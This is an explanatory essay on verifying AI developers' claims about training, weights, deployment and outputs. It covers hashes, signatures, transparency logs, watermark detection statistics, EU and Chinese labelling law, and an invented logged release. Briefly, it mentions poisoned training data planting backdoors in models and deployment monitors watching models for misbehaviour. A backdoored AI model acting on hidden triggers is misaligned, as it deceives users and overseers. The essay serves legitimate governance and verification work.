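# Attested Records or Risk Labels: How to Verify What AI Developers Say About Training and Deployment

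## What developers claim, and how signatures and logs record it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) make many factual claims about their systems, such as how much computing power went into a model, whose text it learned from, and whether the chatbot on offer today is the one that passed a safety test last month. Customers, regulators and foreign governments act on these claims, mostly on trust. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) uses "verification" to mean checking a specific claim, as distinct from assessing a system in general. For example, finding out what data a model learned from is assessment, while confirming or refuting the claim that a given model learned from a given dataset is verification.

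There are two broad ways to police such claims. Developers can label anything risky or AI-made, and everyone treats the rest as ordinary. Alternatively, they can supply signed evidence for what they declare, so that people distrust anything without it. Which is better depends largely on the kind of claim and who might cheat.

### Four kinds of claim

Training claims describe the data, computing power and method used to make a model. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and in a position to know, but few people outside the company are. Regulators use this number to classify models. Kumar and Manning (2025) explain in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that the European Union's AI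 Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that includes systems whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Kaplan's claim doesn't establish which Claude models belong in that class, because a model under 10²⁶ operations could still be above 10²⁵, and "most" doesn't identify the models he meant. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, read the statement as bad news for treaties that would police computing power, and someone who replied had to guess which models it was about.

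*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a more detailed training claim that would list the datasets and their versions, the training scripts, the software environment, settings such as the learning rate and random seeds, the type of chip, and the start and end times of the run. Claims about what a developer did not do are harder to prove. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) considers a developer that wants to show it never trained a model above some compute threshold. It proposes collecting signed receipts for what the developer's chips did and showing that the chips could not also have carried out a run above the threshold, a proof that fails if some chips are left out.

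Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. A weights claim is a claim that a given file is a particular model, for instance the one that an outside evaluator tested. Such claims need checking. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) reports that impostors have uploaded files to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, under names that make them look like the work of reputable organisations.

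Most users send requests to a company's servers and never handle the weights themselves, so they rely on a deployment claim that the service runs specific weights with specific safeguards, such as a filter against military use or an automated monitor that watches the model for misbehaviour. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that cloud customers have no guarantee that an answer came from the intended model. Tang (2026) makes the same complaint about safety reports in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, noting that today's "Model 4.5" and tomorrow's may be different models and that outsiders cannot tell. A safety test is useful to a user only if the weights claim and the deployment claim are both true.

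Finally, output claims are about single items, such as a claim that a particular image came from a particular model. The best-developed format for them comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. Its "content credentials" are signed records that accompany a picture, video or sound file and describe how it was made and edited.

### Attestations, labels and the default rule

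A positive attestation is a signed statement of an item's origin or properties, and the lack of one counts against the item. A negative label marks an item as risky or AI-made, so an item without the label passes as ordinary. The two differ in their default rule, which is whether a checker accepts, refuses or looks more closely at an item that has neither a statement nor a label.

Web browsers rely on positive attestation. If a site claims to be a bank but presents no acceptable certificate, the browser shows a warning page instead of making a secure connection. The "systemic risk" class in European law works more like a negative label, because a model outside the class avoids the extra duties. *Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that developers of high-risk AI should instead have to present evidence that their activities keep risks below thresholds set by a regulator.

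Tan and colleagues describe a gate that checks every outside model before a company uses it, then allows, quarantines or blocks it. In their worked example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and comes in a format that can run hidden code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing. If a trial run in an isolated environment then shows high-risk behaviour, such as unexpected network connections, the gate blocks the model. They have not yet reported measurements of this design. Quarantine is appealing while signatures are rare, because a company that refused every unsigned model would refuse nearly all of them. Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their uploads, but according to Meiklejohn and colleagues, fewer than 2% of models there use the feature.

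Positive attestation and negative labelling use the same cryptography, and nothing in a file determines which policy is applied to it. The Content Authenticity Initiative's developer guide *Writing assertions and actions* shows that one C2PA record format can carry a camera's make, model and time of capture, and also a code for media that a trained algorithm produced. A newsroom that distrusts photographs without camera data is using the format for positive attestation. A social network that puts an "AI" badge on files with the algorithm code, and shows all others without comment, is using it for negative labelling.

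Being "AI-made" is also different from being "risky", though policy debates often conflate the two. An AI-drawn birthday card is harmless, while a genuine photograph of a riot can do real damage if it is posted with the wrong city in the caption, even though any test for AI should find that it was not AI-made. C2PA deliberately avoids assessing risk, and its specification, *Content Credentials*, rules out judging whether provenance data is "good" or "bad". A picture can also be only partly AI-made, and C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) describes how to mark the regions that an AI tool changed.

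### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, a change to a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a hash. Two people with copies of a model can therefore check that the copies match by comparing 64 characters instead of two terabytes of data.

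Cost is no obstacle here. Meiklejohn and colleagues wrote software that cuts a large model into chunks C₁ to Cₙ, hashes each chunk, and then hashes the list of results:

H( H(C₁) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ) )

where ‖ means joining end to end. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, the largest open model they tried (Llama-3.1-405B, about 2,276 gigabytes) took some 32 minutes to hash. Signing the result added about half a second. A service can run such a comparison every time it starts. In the system that *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes, a loader compares the downloaded weights with recorded hashes before it lets the model run.

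However, a hash depends on a file's exact bytes, not on how the model behaves. Compressing a model's weights to save memory changes the hash entirely, even if the model answers almost exactly as before. Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but a mismatch doesn't show what differs.

Hashes also let someone fix a statement now and reveal it later. The short value published in advance is a commitment. If m is the secret data and r a long random number, the committer publishes

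c = H( m ‖ r )

and keeps m and r private. On the day of disclosure the committer releases both, and anyone can recompute c. The random number matters when m is easy to guess. Without it, a reader could hash "yes" and "no" and see which one fits.

Anthropic already does something similar with software flaws. Its models find security holes in open-source programs, and publishing the details at once would help attackers, so Anthropic (2026) lists a hash of each finding in a ledger and reveals the details after a waiting period. On November 2, 2026, the ledger held 7,349 entries. Withdrawn entries keep their hash and stay visible. The "date committed" beside each hash comes from Anthropic's own records, and the company notes that it can be earlier than the day on which it computed or first listed the hash. The ledger therefore commits Anthropic to what it says it found, but a sceptic would need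 an independent copy of the page from the time to prove when the hash was listed.

### Signatures and certificates

Anyone can compute a file's hash, so a hash alone does not show who vouches for the file, but a digital signature can. The signer generates two linked numbers, a private key to keep secret and a public key to share. The signer's software computes the signature from the private key and the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the file, but nobody can feasibly produce a matching signature without the private key.

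Anyone can generate a key pair and call it Google's, so a verifier also needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a third party's signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name. Certificate authorities (CAs) issue certificates for web domains. Sigstore, an open-source signing project on which Meiklejohn and colleagues build, uses certificates for software and models. The publisher's computer makes a new key pair, and the publisher logs in to an account with, say, Google or Microsoft. Sigstore's own authority then issues a certificate, typically valid for ten minutes, that ties the new key to that account. The publisher signs the model's hash, sends the signature to a public log and no longer needs the private key. Short-lived keys leave a thief less to steal, but control of the account now matters a great deal.

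A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed the content and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the content is true. If a developer signs the sentence "this model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train" when the real figure is ten times higher, the signature will still verify. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a general format for signed claims about people and things, states that a credential can be verifiable and its contents false. C2PA (2025) limits the check on a content credential to whether the record is well formed and free from tampering. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own scheme, since a signed model gives its user no information about what the model does or how the publisher made it.

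A signature on a false statement is still useful because the developer cannot later deny having made the statement. The signature becomes evidence against the developer, but only if someone discovers that the statement is false.

### Logs and the people who read them

Signatures also fail undetected when somebody steals the signing key. transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* gives the example of a phone maker whose update key is stolen. The thief signs a malicious update and sends it to one targeted customer. The customer's phone verifies the signature and installs the update, and the phone maker never learns of the attack.

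The usual remedy is a transparency log, a public record that an operator can add entries to. The log uses a tree of hashes (a Merkle tree) so that nobody can remove or alter an entry without detection. If phones refuse any update missing from the log, the thief has to publish the malicious update where the phone maker can see it. *What Makes a Log Transparent?* (Lavagnino, 2026) describes logs as a way to detect problems and respond to them. Logs do not prevent the bad signature, and they help only if someone reads them.

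A working system therefore depends on people as well as mathematics. The *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for Trillian, an open-source program for running logs, sets out who has to do what, using web certificates as its example. The table adapts its roles and shows a deployment claim beside the certificate example.

| Part | Web certificate | "This service runs the evaluated model" |
|---|---|---|
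| Claimant, who makes the claim | Certificate authority | AI developer |
| Signer, whose key signs it | Certificate authority | Developer, or a chip in its data centre |
| Log | Public certificate logs | A public list of model hashes, if one exists |
| Monitor, who looks for false entries | Domain owner | Unclear |
| Relying party, who acts on the claim | Browser | Customer or regulator |
| Sanction | Browser maker stops trusting the authority | Fine, lost contract or withdrawn licence |

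A domain owner knows whether it asked for a certificate, so it can easily spot a false one, but no outsider knows as much about a training run or the inside of a data centre. Trillian requires every claim to be falsifiable, so someone must first build a way to show when an AI developer's claim is false.

A browser connects at once and leaves the domain owner to object afterwards, which Trillian calls "trust but verify". The alternative is to verify before use, and Trillian advises demanding more verification as the possible loss grows. Checking afterwards may be enough for a customer-service chatbot, but it is poorly suited to releasing a dangerous model's weights, because nobody can recall them.

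### Five adversaries

Trillian's *Claimant Model In-Depth* lists reasons a trusted party might issue a false claim, including software bugs, human error, greed, a disloyal employee, coercion and stolen keys. These reasons, together with threats from outsiders, fall into five types of adversary.

A careless developer means no harm but uploads the wrong file or forgets a dataset. Routine hash comparisons detect the wrong file but miss the forgotten dataset, because the developer never hashed it.

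An outside forger has no access to the developer's keys and tries to pass off a fake as the developer's work. Signatures are designed to expose such fakes, provided the relying party requires a signature and checks the name attached to it. The name must be checked because a forger can register a lookalike name and obtain a valid signature under it.

A dishonest developer controls its own signing keys, so it can sign statements it knows are false. Commitments and logs hold it to one account, but they do not ensure that the account is true.

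The next kind of attacker is an intruder, or a disloyal employee, with access to a signer's key or the account that controls it. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, any of which might have let a stranger publish under someone else's name. The attacker's signatures are valid, so the key's rightful owner has to detect them by watching the log for signatures it never made. This defence depends on the owner wanting to catch the attacker, so it is useless against a dishonest owner.

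A state can do what the others do, and it can also order a company or a certificate authority to sign. Under a treaty, it may be the one making the claim while also controlling the sites that inspectors want to see. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers chips that sign certificates for the work they perform, so that one government could show another which code and data produced a model. The certificates cover only the chips that a government declares, so an undeclared second cluster would produce no false statement for anyone to check.

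## The case for labelling AI outputs and risky models

Hashes, signatures and logs help people who check them, but most people who see an AI-made picture don't check. Supporters of labelling want the company behind the picture to tell them that AI made it. In the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, argues that Europeans have "a right to know" whether AI has made or altered what they see, hear or read.

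### Why supporters prefer labels

A label puts the work on whoever runs the AI system. Fairly few companies offer image generators, and each can mark a picture when its system produces it. If people instead distrusted anything without proof of origin, the work would fall on everyone else, including the photographer with a ten-year-old camera and the pensioner who scans a wedding album. They have no signing keys, so their genuine pictures would look suspect. Labelling lets them carry on as before, and they don't have to identify themselves to be believed. People who use AI also keep their privacy. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a mark concerns how content was made, not who made it, and AI companies should not process information about the creator to apply it.

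Labels also add little delay or expense. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the hidden mark in Claude's text has a negligible effect on speed and adds no words for customers to pay for.

Labels also reveal very little. The training record that Tan and colleagues propose would expose much that a developer hides from its competitors, but a mark identifying a file as AI-made reveals none of it. The European Commission does not ask for a full history of the file.

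The last argument is that most people who use AI to illustrate a newsletter or draft a product description aren't trying to fool anyone, and they have no reason to remove a mark they never notice. A mark that the system adds by default covers all this output without anyone having to remember it. Somebody who wants to deceive can often remove the mark, but everybody else's audience can still use it to identify AI output. The Commission's documents do not measure what share of AI output is made without intent to deceive. It is plausibly a large majority, although the small remainder that people disguise may cause most of the harm.

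### Four ways to mark content

A visible label is the simplest kind, because the viewer needs no software to read it. Companies that sign the EU's code for such labels promise to use an icon or a few words, placed where people will notice them at once and normally embedded in the content itself (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). A spoken notice can accompany the label. The European Commission wants the notice repeated where possible in a video that people may join halfway through.

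Signed metadata is a record attached to the file. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires signatories to record whether AI made or manipulated the content and to sign the record. The code names no product, but IPTC, a standards body for the news media, concludes that only C2PA's content credentials meet the description. Metadata can include details such as the name of the AI system and the time of creation. However, it is stored separately from the image itself, so a screenshot doesn't preserve it, and plain text has no place to store it.

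A watermark is embedded in the content itself. In an image, it consists of small pixel changes that a detector can find but a person can't see. OpenAI uses content credentials to carry detailed information and Google's SynthID watermark as a backup for files that lose their metadata. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as SynthID partners alongside OpenAI.

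The AI company can also keep the evidence on its own servers. For pictures and sound, it can store a "perceptual hash" of each item, a fingerprint that, unlike a SHA-256 hash, stays much the same when someone resizes or recompresses the file. For text, it can log the output. A later match shows that the item came from the company's system, and the file contains no mark for a deceiver to strip out. But the company must keep records of what its customers made. Bontcheva and colleagues therefore make fingerprints and logs optional, and they require any company that uses them to let customers control what it keeps and for how long. They also don't accept this method as sufficient on its own.

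### The arithmetic of a text watermark

Language models write in tokens, words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random. Kirchenbauer and colleagues showed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) how to hide a signal in these draws. Before each draw, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list, which holds a fraction γ of all tokens, and a "red" list, then gives the green tokens a small bonus. A reader notices nothing because the lists change at every step, but a detector with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens.

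If the writer knew nothing of the key, each token has a probability γ of being green. A text of T tokens should then contain about γT green ones, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). For a text with g green tokens, the detector computes how many standard deviations the count lies above that expectation:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Suppose T = 200, γ = 0.5 and g = 130. Chance alone would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. The text has 30 more than that, so z = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2. Roughly one unmarked text in 90,000 would score as high. A platform that scanned a million human-written passages of this length and flagged every score of 4.2 or more would wrongly accuse about a dozen people. (The calculation treats tokens as independent. Repeated phrases break this assumption, so a careful detector counts each repeated sequence only once.)

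Detection is much more reliable for longer passages. If 65% of the tokens are green, as in this example, z is 0.3√T. A passage of 50 tokens scores only 2.1, which about one unmarked passage in 60 would reach by chance, while a passage of 800 tokens scores 8.5. This helps to explain why Bontcheva and colleagues exempt very short text and accept that marks may be less reliable on free-form text than on very long text. Their code requires a watermark for free-form text of more than 200 tokens.

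The 2023 scheme is now useful mainly for explaining how watermarking works. Its bonus for green tokens changes the model's odds and can push it towards a slightly worse word. Anthropic instead uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and which changes only the source of the randomness. In Anthropic's example, a sentence about the weather could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number decides. With the watermark, the secret key and the last few words decide, and each word still appears about as often as before. In Google DeepMind's published method, the software draws several candidate tokens at the model's usual odds, and the key picks a winner in a knockout tournament. The detector looks for text whose tokens have won more often than chance would explain. The formula differs from the one above, but the reasoning is the same.

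Google DeepMind tried the method on part of the live traffic of its chatbot, Gemini, and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between responses with and without it. The signal is weak where few words could plausibly come next. For example, only "Mathematica" fits after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", and much computer code is similarly constrained.

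Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that watermark their text, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. Six of the older models may not watermark reliably if a customer changes the settings that control randomness. OpenAI has been slower to mark text. In summer 2026 it was marking images, extending the marks to audio and still working on other formats.

A hidden watermark informs only people who have a detector, which weakens the claim that labels reach the person exposed to the content. Anthropic offers its text detector to regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and similar organisations, plus some businesses, but not yet to the general public. The EU's code permits this restriction because doubtful results could mislead people. EU law says that people must get the information no later than their first exposure to the content. For hidden marks, the European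 Commission interprets "first exposure" as the moment when someone opens the detector to check an item. That reading is strained, because someone who reads a Claude-written paragraph without suspecting that AI wrote it will learn nothing from the watermark unless a website detects it and displays the result.

A positive result is also ambiguous, because Anthropic cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* criticises press coverage for presenting Claude's marking as broader than it is.

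### The law in Europe and China

The main European labelling rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act. Companies that supply AI systems ("providers") must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video with detectable marks that software can read. Businesses and other professional users ("deployers") must disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Such text needs no label if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. People who use AI for personal purposes have no duty to label.

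The European Commission also exempts several kinds of output from the hidden marks, including source code, single words and messages that only machines read. It counts translation as a minor alteration that needs no mark. Anthropic still watermarks translations, reasoning that Claude chooses every word. An essay written by a person can therefore carry an AI mark just because Claude translated it into French.

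Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Legislators gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the hidden marks, but allowed no delay for the visible labels. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine for unmarked output as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The code by Bontcheva and colleagues, published on 10 June 2026, requires both signed metadata and a watermark for images, audio, video and documents in formats such as PDF, because neither is good enough alone. Free-form text needs only the watermark. Signatories must let people check for the marks, normally free of charge. By 2 February 2027 they must also make their detectors work together, because fact-checkers now have to try one company's tool after another.

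Signing the code is voluntary. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate on 8 and 9 July. Regulators will therefore focus on whether signatories follow it, and may reduce fines for good conduct. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in other ways. By 18 November, the European Commission counted 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the part for suppliers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The image company Midjourney and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the list, though the law applies to any company that offers such a system in the EU.

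Enforcement has barely begun. 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report from the day the grace period ended, calls a Polish office that opened on 28 October the EU's first fully formed national AI enforcer. It mentions no investigation or fine over missing marks. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that by March, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission whom to contact about market surveillance. The other states' delay matters less for the biggest chatbots, because the Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

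Even so, the law has already changed what companies do. Anthropic says it watermarks text to comply with the EU's AI Act, and that it does so worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the marks to one region. This is good evidence for the supporters' claim that labelling is practical, but showing that labels reduce deception would require a study of readers.

China acted earlier, when the Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025. The measures require visible labels on content that could confuse the public, and hidden labels in the file's metadata that include the supplier's name or code and a number for the item. The biggest difference from Europe is that Chinese social networks have to check what users upload. The network must tell viewers that a file is AI-made if the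 metadata identifies it as such, that it may be AI-made if only the uploader says so, or that the network suspects it is AI-made if it merely finds traces of AI.

The Chinese rules require platforms to turn a hidden mark into a label viewers can see, and to check unmarked uploads more closely before treating them as ordinary content. The European Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks, but Article 50 places no obligation on a platform that merely carries other people's content. China's approach is better at getting the label to viewers, but it protects privacy less. For example, a user there can ask for a copy without the visible label but must accept responsibility for it, and the supplier must keep a record of who received it for at least six months.

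### Labels on whole models

A developer can also label a model by declaring that it has crossed a risk threshold and accepting extra duties. The AI Act sets one such threshold at 10²⁵ training operations. A developer whose general-purpose model passes it must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can apply this label on its own initiative, but ordinarily the developer counts the operations.

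Anthropic bases its own thresholds on what a model can do. One covers help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and a higher one covers help with novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Such declarations have practical consequences. When Anthropic first applied its stricter protections, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, they included both tighter security around the model's weights and filters to block answers useful for making weapons.

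The argument for labelling risky models resembles the argument for labelling pictures. Developers release many models, most of which could not help anyone build a weapon, and demanding a safety dossier for models such as spam filters would be wasteful. A label directs attention to the few models that need it, without requiring developers to publish their weights or training data.

But the label is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Nobody can read a model's abilities off its weights, so the developer has to infer them from experiments, such as giving the model problems that a weapons specialist would face. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers prompted it poorly or gave it the wrong tools. Novel weapons are especially hard to test for, because testers have no known answers to check against for a weapon that nobody has designed. In *Fable and Mythos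 5.2* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews major model releases, agreed with Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2. He doubted, though, that such tests would catch a step change in advance, and if he is right, the label will come too late when it matters most.

A risk label also depends on the developer's candour. The company decides whether to apply the label, and takes on extra duties if it does. It also chooses the tests, interprets borderline results and often has a launch date in mind. When a model has no label, outsiders can't tell whether it is harmless, the tests missed something or the company kept quiet. Marks on outputs are easier to police, because a regulator can generate a thousand essays with a chatbot and run them through the detector. Dangerous abilities can't be checked so simply, partly because the safeguards on the public version hide what the underlying model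 can do.

Defenders of labels can reply that a developer does not need to wait for proof. Anthropic applied the protections to Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold, though it had not established that it had. A rule of labelling whenever in doubt would catch more dangerous models, but labels would lose some of their appeal because developers would need evidence to avoid them, which is close to requiring positive attestation.

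Supporters of labelling can also argue that publishing a judgement lets critics challenge it. Mowshowitz could assess the decision on Mythos 5.2 because Anthropic had announced it. A threshold based on computing power leaves less room for judgement. But if Kaplan's account of Anthropic's 2026 models is right, a model can be among the most capable in the world without an exceptional training run, so a fixed threshold will separate dangerous models from harmless ones less well each year.

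Their best reply is that signing a test report would not improve a badly designed test either. This is a fair answer to Mowshowitz's doubt, but it is less convincing on whether developers are candid, because a developer that had to commit to its list of tests before seeing the results would find it harder to leave out one that went badly.

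## The case for attested records of training, weights and deployment

Supporters of attested records want developers to commit to much more than a list of safety tests. They also want signed records of the training data, the weights and the service that customers use. Their argument has four premises:

- Whoever gains from hiding a fact will not label it.
- Nobody can quietly rewrite a record after committing to it.
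- Relying parties can refuse anything that has no record.
- A false signed statement is lasting evidence against its signer.

A developer with something to hide won't log it either, so the argument depends heavily on what happens to developers that stay silent.

### How buyers treat silence

In theory, buyers can force sellers to disclose quality by drawing conclusions from silence. The economists Grossman and Milgrom explained how in separate 1981 papers, which VoxEU, an economics website, cites in its advice on disclosure. Suppose an independent tester gives every model a safety score from 1 to 5, all equally likely. Each developer can publish its score or withhold it, but can't fake it. If buyers assume that a silent developer has the average score, 3, then developers with a 4 or 5 will publish. The silent ones now average 2, so developers with a 3 publish too. That lowers the average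 to 1.5, so developers with a 2 also publish. Only developers with a 1 stay silent, and buyers can infer their score.

People are less suspicious of silence than this. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had volunteers play a simple disclosure game in a laboratory. Players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and tended to withhold it when it wasn't, which supports the premise about hiding. But the players who had to interpret silence were not sceptical enough unless they had repeated feedback. Someone who buys an AI service once a year gets little feedback, so a fixed rule is safer than relying on each buyer's suspicion.

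Honest publishers may also have reasons to withhold a record. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that they may want to keep their training data private. The more such reasons there are, the less a buyer can infer from a missing record. However, Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, expect competition to tempt even ordinary developers to under-report how much training a model needed, or how many unplanned changes they made to get it working.

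Software repositories show how much it matters to reject unsigned packages. Maven Central, a repository for Java software, requires a signature on every package. PyPI, its counterpart for Python, made signatures optional. Few publishers used them, users couldn't verify many of them, and PyPI dropped the feature in 2023. Model-sharing sites could adopt Maven Central's rule, and government purchasers and insurers could require attested records in their contracts.

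However, a buyer can refuse a model only if there is a better one to choose. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that developers train most modern models on as much of the internet as they can get. Even with thorough records, a newspaper that wants a good writing model trained without copyrighted text might not find one.

### What a commitment fixes

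Meiklejohn and colleagues show how a developer could commit to its training data without revealing it. The developer hashes each document, then combines the hashes in a tree until a single root hash remains, and publishes the root with the model. If a novelist asks whether a particular book is in the set, the developer supplies the hashes that sit beside the path from the book to the root, and the novelist recomputes the root. In a balanced tree of 100 million documents, the path has about 27 steps, because 2²⁷ is about 134 million. At 32 bytes each, the supplied hashes total less than a kilobyte.

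To prove that a book is absent, the developer uses a secret key to calculate the one position in the tree where the book would have to be, proves that the calculation is correct, and shows that the book isn't there. The novelist learns nothing about the other documents. In a benchmark with 100 million entries, the commitment took 96 seconds to build, and each proof took tens of microseconds.

The proof covers only the developer's list, though, and the list may not match what the model was trained on. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the solution to future work. The proof also relies on exact matching, so a developer could change one comma in an article, train on the altered copy and truthfully prove that the original isn't on the list. The article's owner can't rely on the model's output to settle the matter either. Shen and colleagues cite research in which language models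 reproduced passages whose word sequences had not appeared in their training data.

Even so, an early commitment makes lying harder, because the developer has to decide what to lie about in advance. A developer that commits to a list of its training data in March doesn't know which publisher will sue in October, so it doesn't know which articles to leave off. This protection is weaker for obviously contentious material, such as pirated books, because a developer can leave it off from the start.

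Even when a false statement is signed and logged, someone still has to discover that it is false, and the penalty has to be large enough to deter. American food labels are a discouraging precedent. They identify the maker, yet Shen and colleagues report that when the Food and Drug Administration sampled products in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

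The penalties for AI developers can be small too. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data, and Shen and colleagues put the likely maximum fine at $2,500 per violation. A developer that saved $1 million by concealing a dataset would have to pay for 400 violations before it lost money. Admitting to using copyrighted data could bring a far more expensive lawsuit, so some developers may rationally prefer the fine. Signed records make this problem worse because they leave lasting evidence. The more useful that evidence would be to a plaintiff, the more reason the developer has not to sign, and only a penalty for silence can outweigh that reason.

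A developer caught in a lie can also claim that someone stole its signing key. A public log weakens that excuse, because a developer monitoring the log could have objected to the false entry the same day.

### Who writes the record

The most obvious objection to attested records is that a developer can sign a false one. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a blockchain, a log that many computers keep jointly, would preserve the error permanently.

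One response is to stop relying on the developer to write the record. *AIBoMGen* (2026) proposes a platform that runs the training job and records the data, settings and resulting model. Aguirre and Millet describe a similar tool, AICert, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, built with the security company Mithril Security. AICert uses a security chip found in most servers. The chip records hashes of the software when the machine starts, then ties the hashes of the training code and data to the hash of the finished weights.

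AICert was an early prototype. In 2024 it could certify only fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and only with public data on Microsoft's Azure cloud. No outsider had audited it. Aguirre and Millet also claim too much when they write that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. They later concede that the project doesn't detect poisoned data, which can put a backdoor into a model.

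Another reply is to have different organisations sign different facts. A publisher can sign the licence for its books, an outside evaluator can sign the test results, and a cloud company can sign a statement of how many chips the developer rented. To lie, the developer then needs an accomplice or has to deceive several organisations consistently. This works less well for a developer that owns its data centres and does its own testing.

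Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, has proposed a three-step scheme for frontier models. First, every version a developer deploys would carry a hash in its name and always give the same answer to the same input. Similarly, operating system makers can already list a hash for each component. Second, the developer would run its safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, and permanently record the inputs and complete transcripts.

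The third step deals with the secrecy of the weights, which keeps outsiders from checking a published hash against the file itself. Tang would have the developer place the exact deployed model in escrow and commit in advance to a date or condition for its release, such as when public models exceed it on every tracked risk. Anyone could then hash the file and replay the old tests. Before the release, zero-knowledge proofs could show, without revealing the weights, that the committed model produced a given answer.

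The escrow is the best idea in the scheme, because a developer would know that a lie would eventually be exposed. But customers might not learn until 2029 that a company misled them in 2026. An independent party would also have to decide when the release condition is met, since a developer could argue indefinitely that its old model is still dangerous in some respect. A complete transcript of one test session does not rule out other sessions that the developer ran elsewhere and did not disclose.

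### An invented release with five entries

Suppose a company called Fenwick AI trains a model and makes five signed entries in a public log. Outsiders copy the log every day, so Fenwick can't change an entry or its date without being noticed.

| Entry | A lie it exposes | A lie it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March: commitment to the training data | A newspaper sues in October, and Fenwick produces a new list without the paper's articles | Fenwick left the articles off the list in March and trained on them anyway |
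| 4 March: training settings, with a planned total of 9 × 10²⁴ operations | Fenwick later claims that it planned a different run | Fenwick carried on training past the planned total |
| 20 May: hash of the final checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights | Fenwick gives an inspector a tamer model and calls it the original | The weights came from other data or settings than those in the log |
| 2 June: transcript of the safety evaluation, with the tested model's hash | Fenwick rewrites a bad answer or raises a score | Fenwick ran the test ten times and logged the best run |
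| 10 June: hash of the served model | Fenwick advertises the June results for an updated model with a different hash | Fenwick logs the tested model's hash and runs another model on its servers |

If the same hash appears in all of the last three entries, Fenwick has committed itself to the claim that it finished, tested and deployed the same model. But an honest developer that compresses its model after testing will fail this comparison. Fenwick should either test the compressed file or log the conversion so that an inspector can repeat it.

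Nothing in the log connects the data and settings from March to the weights from May. Tan and colleagues propose binding the training claims to the hash of the finished model, so that nobody can attach them to another file. This doesn't prove that the claims are true, which would require a proof of training.

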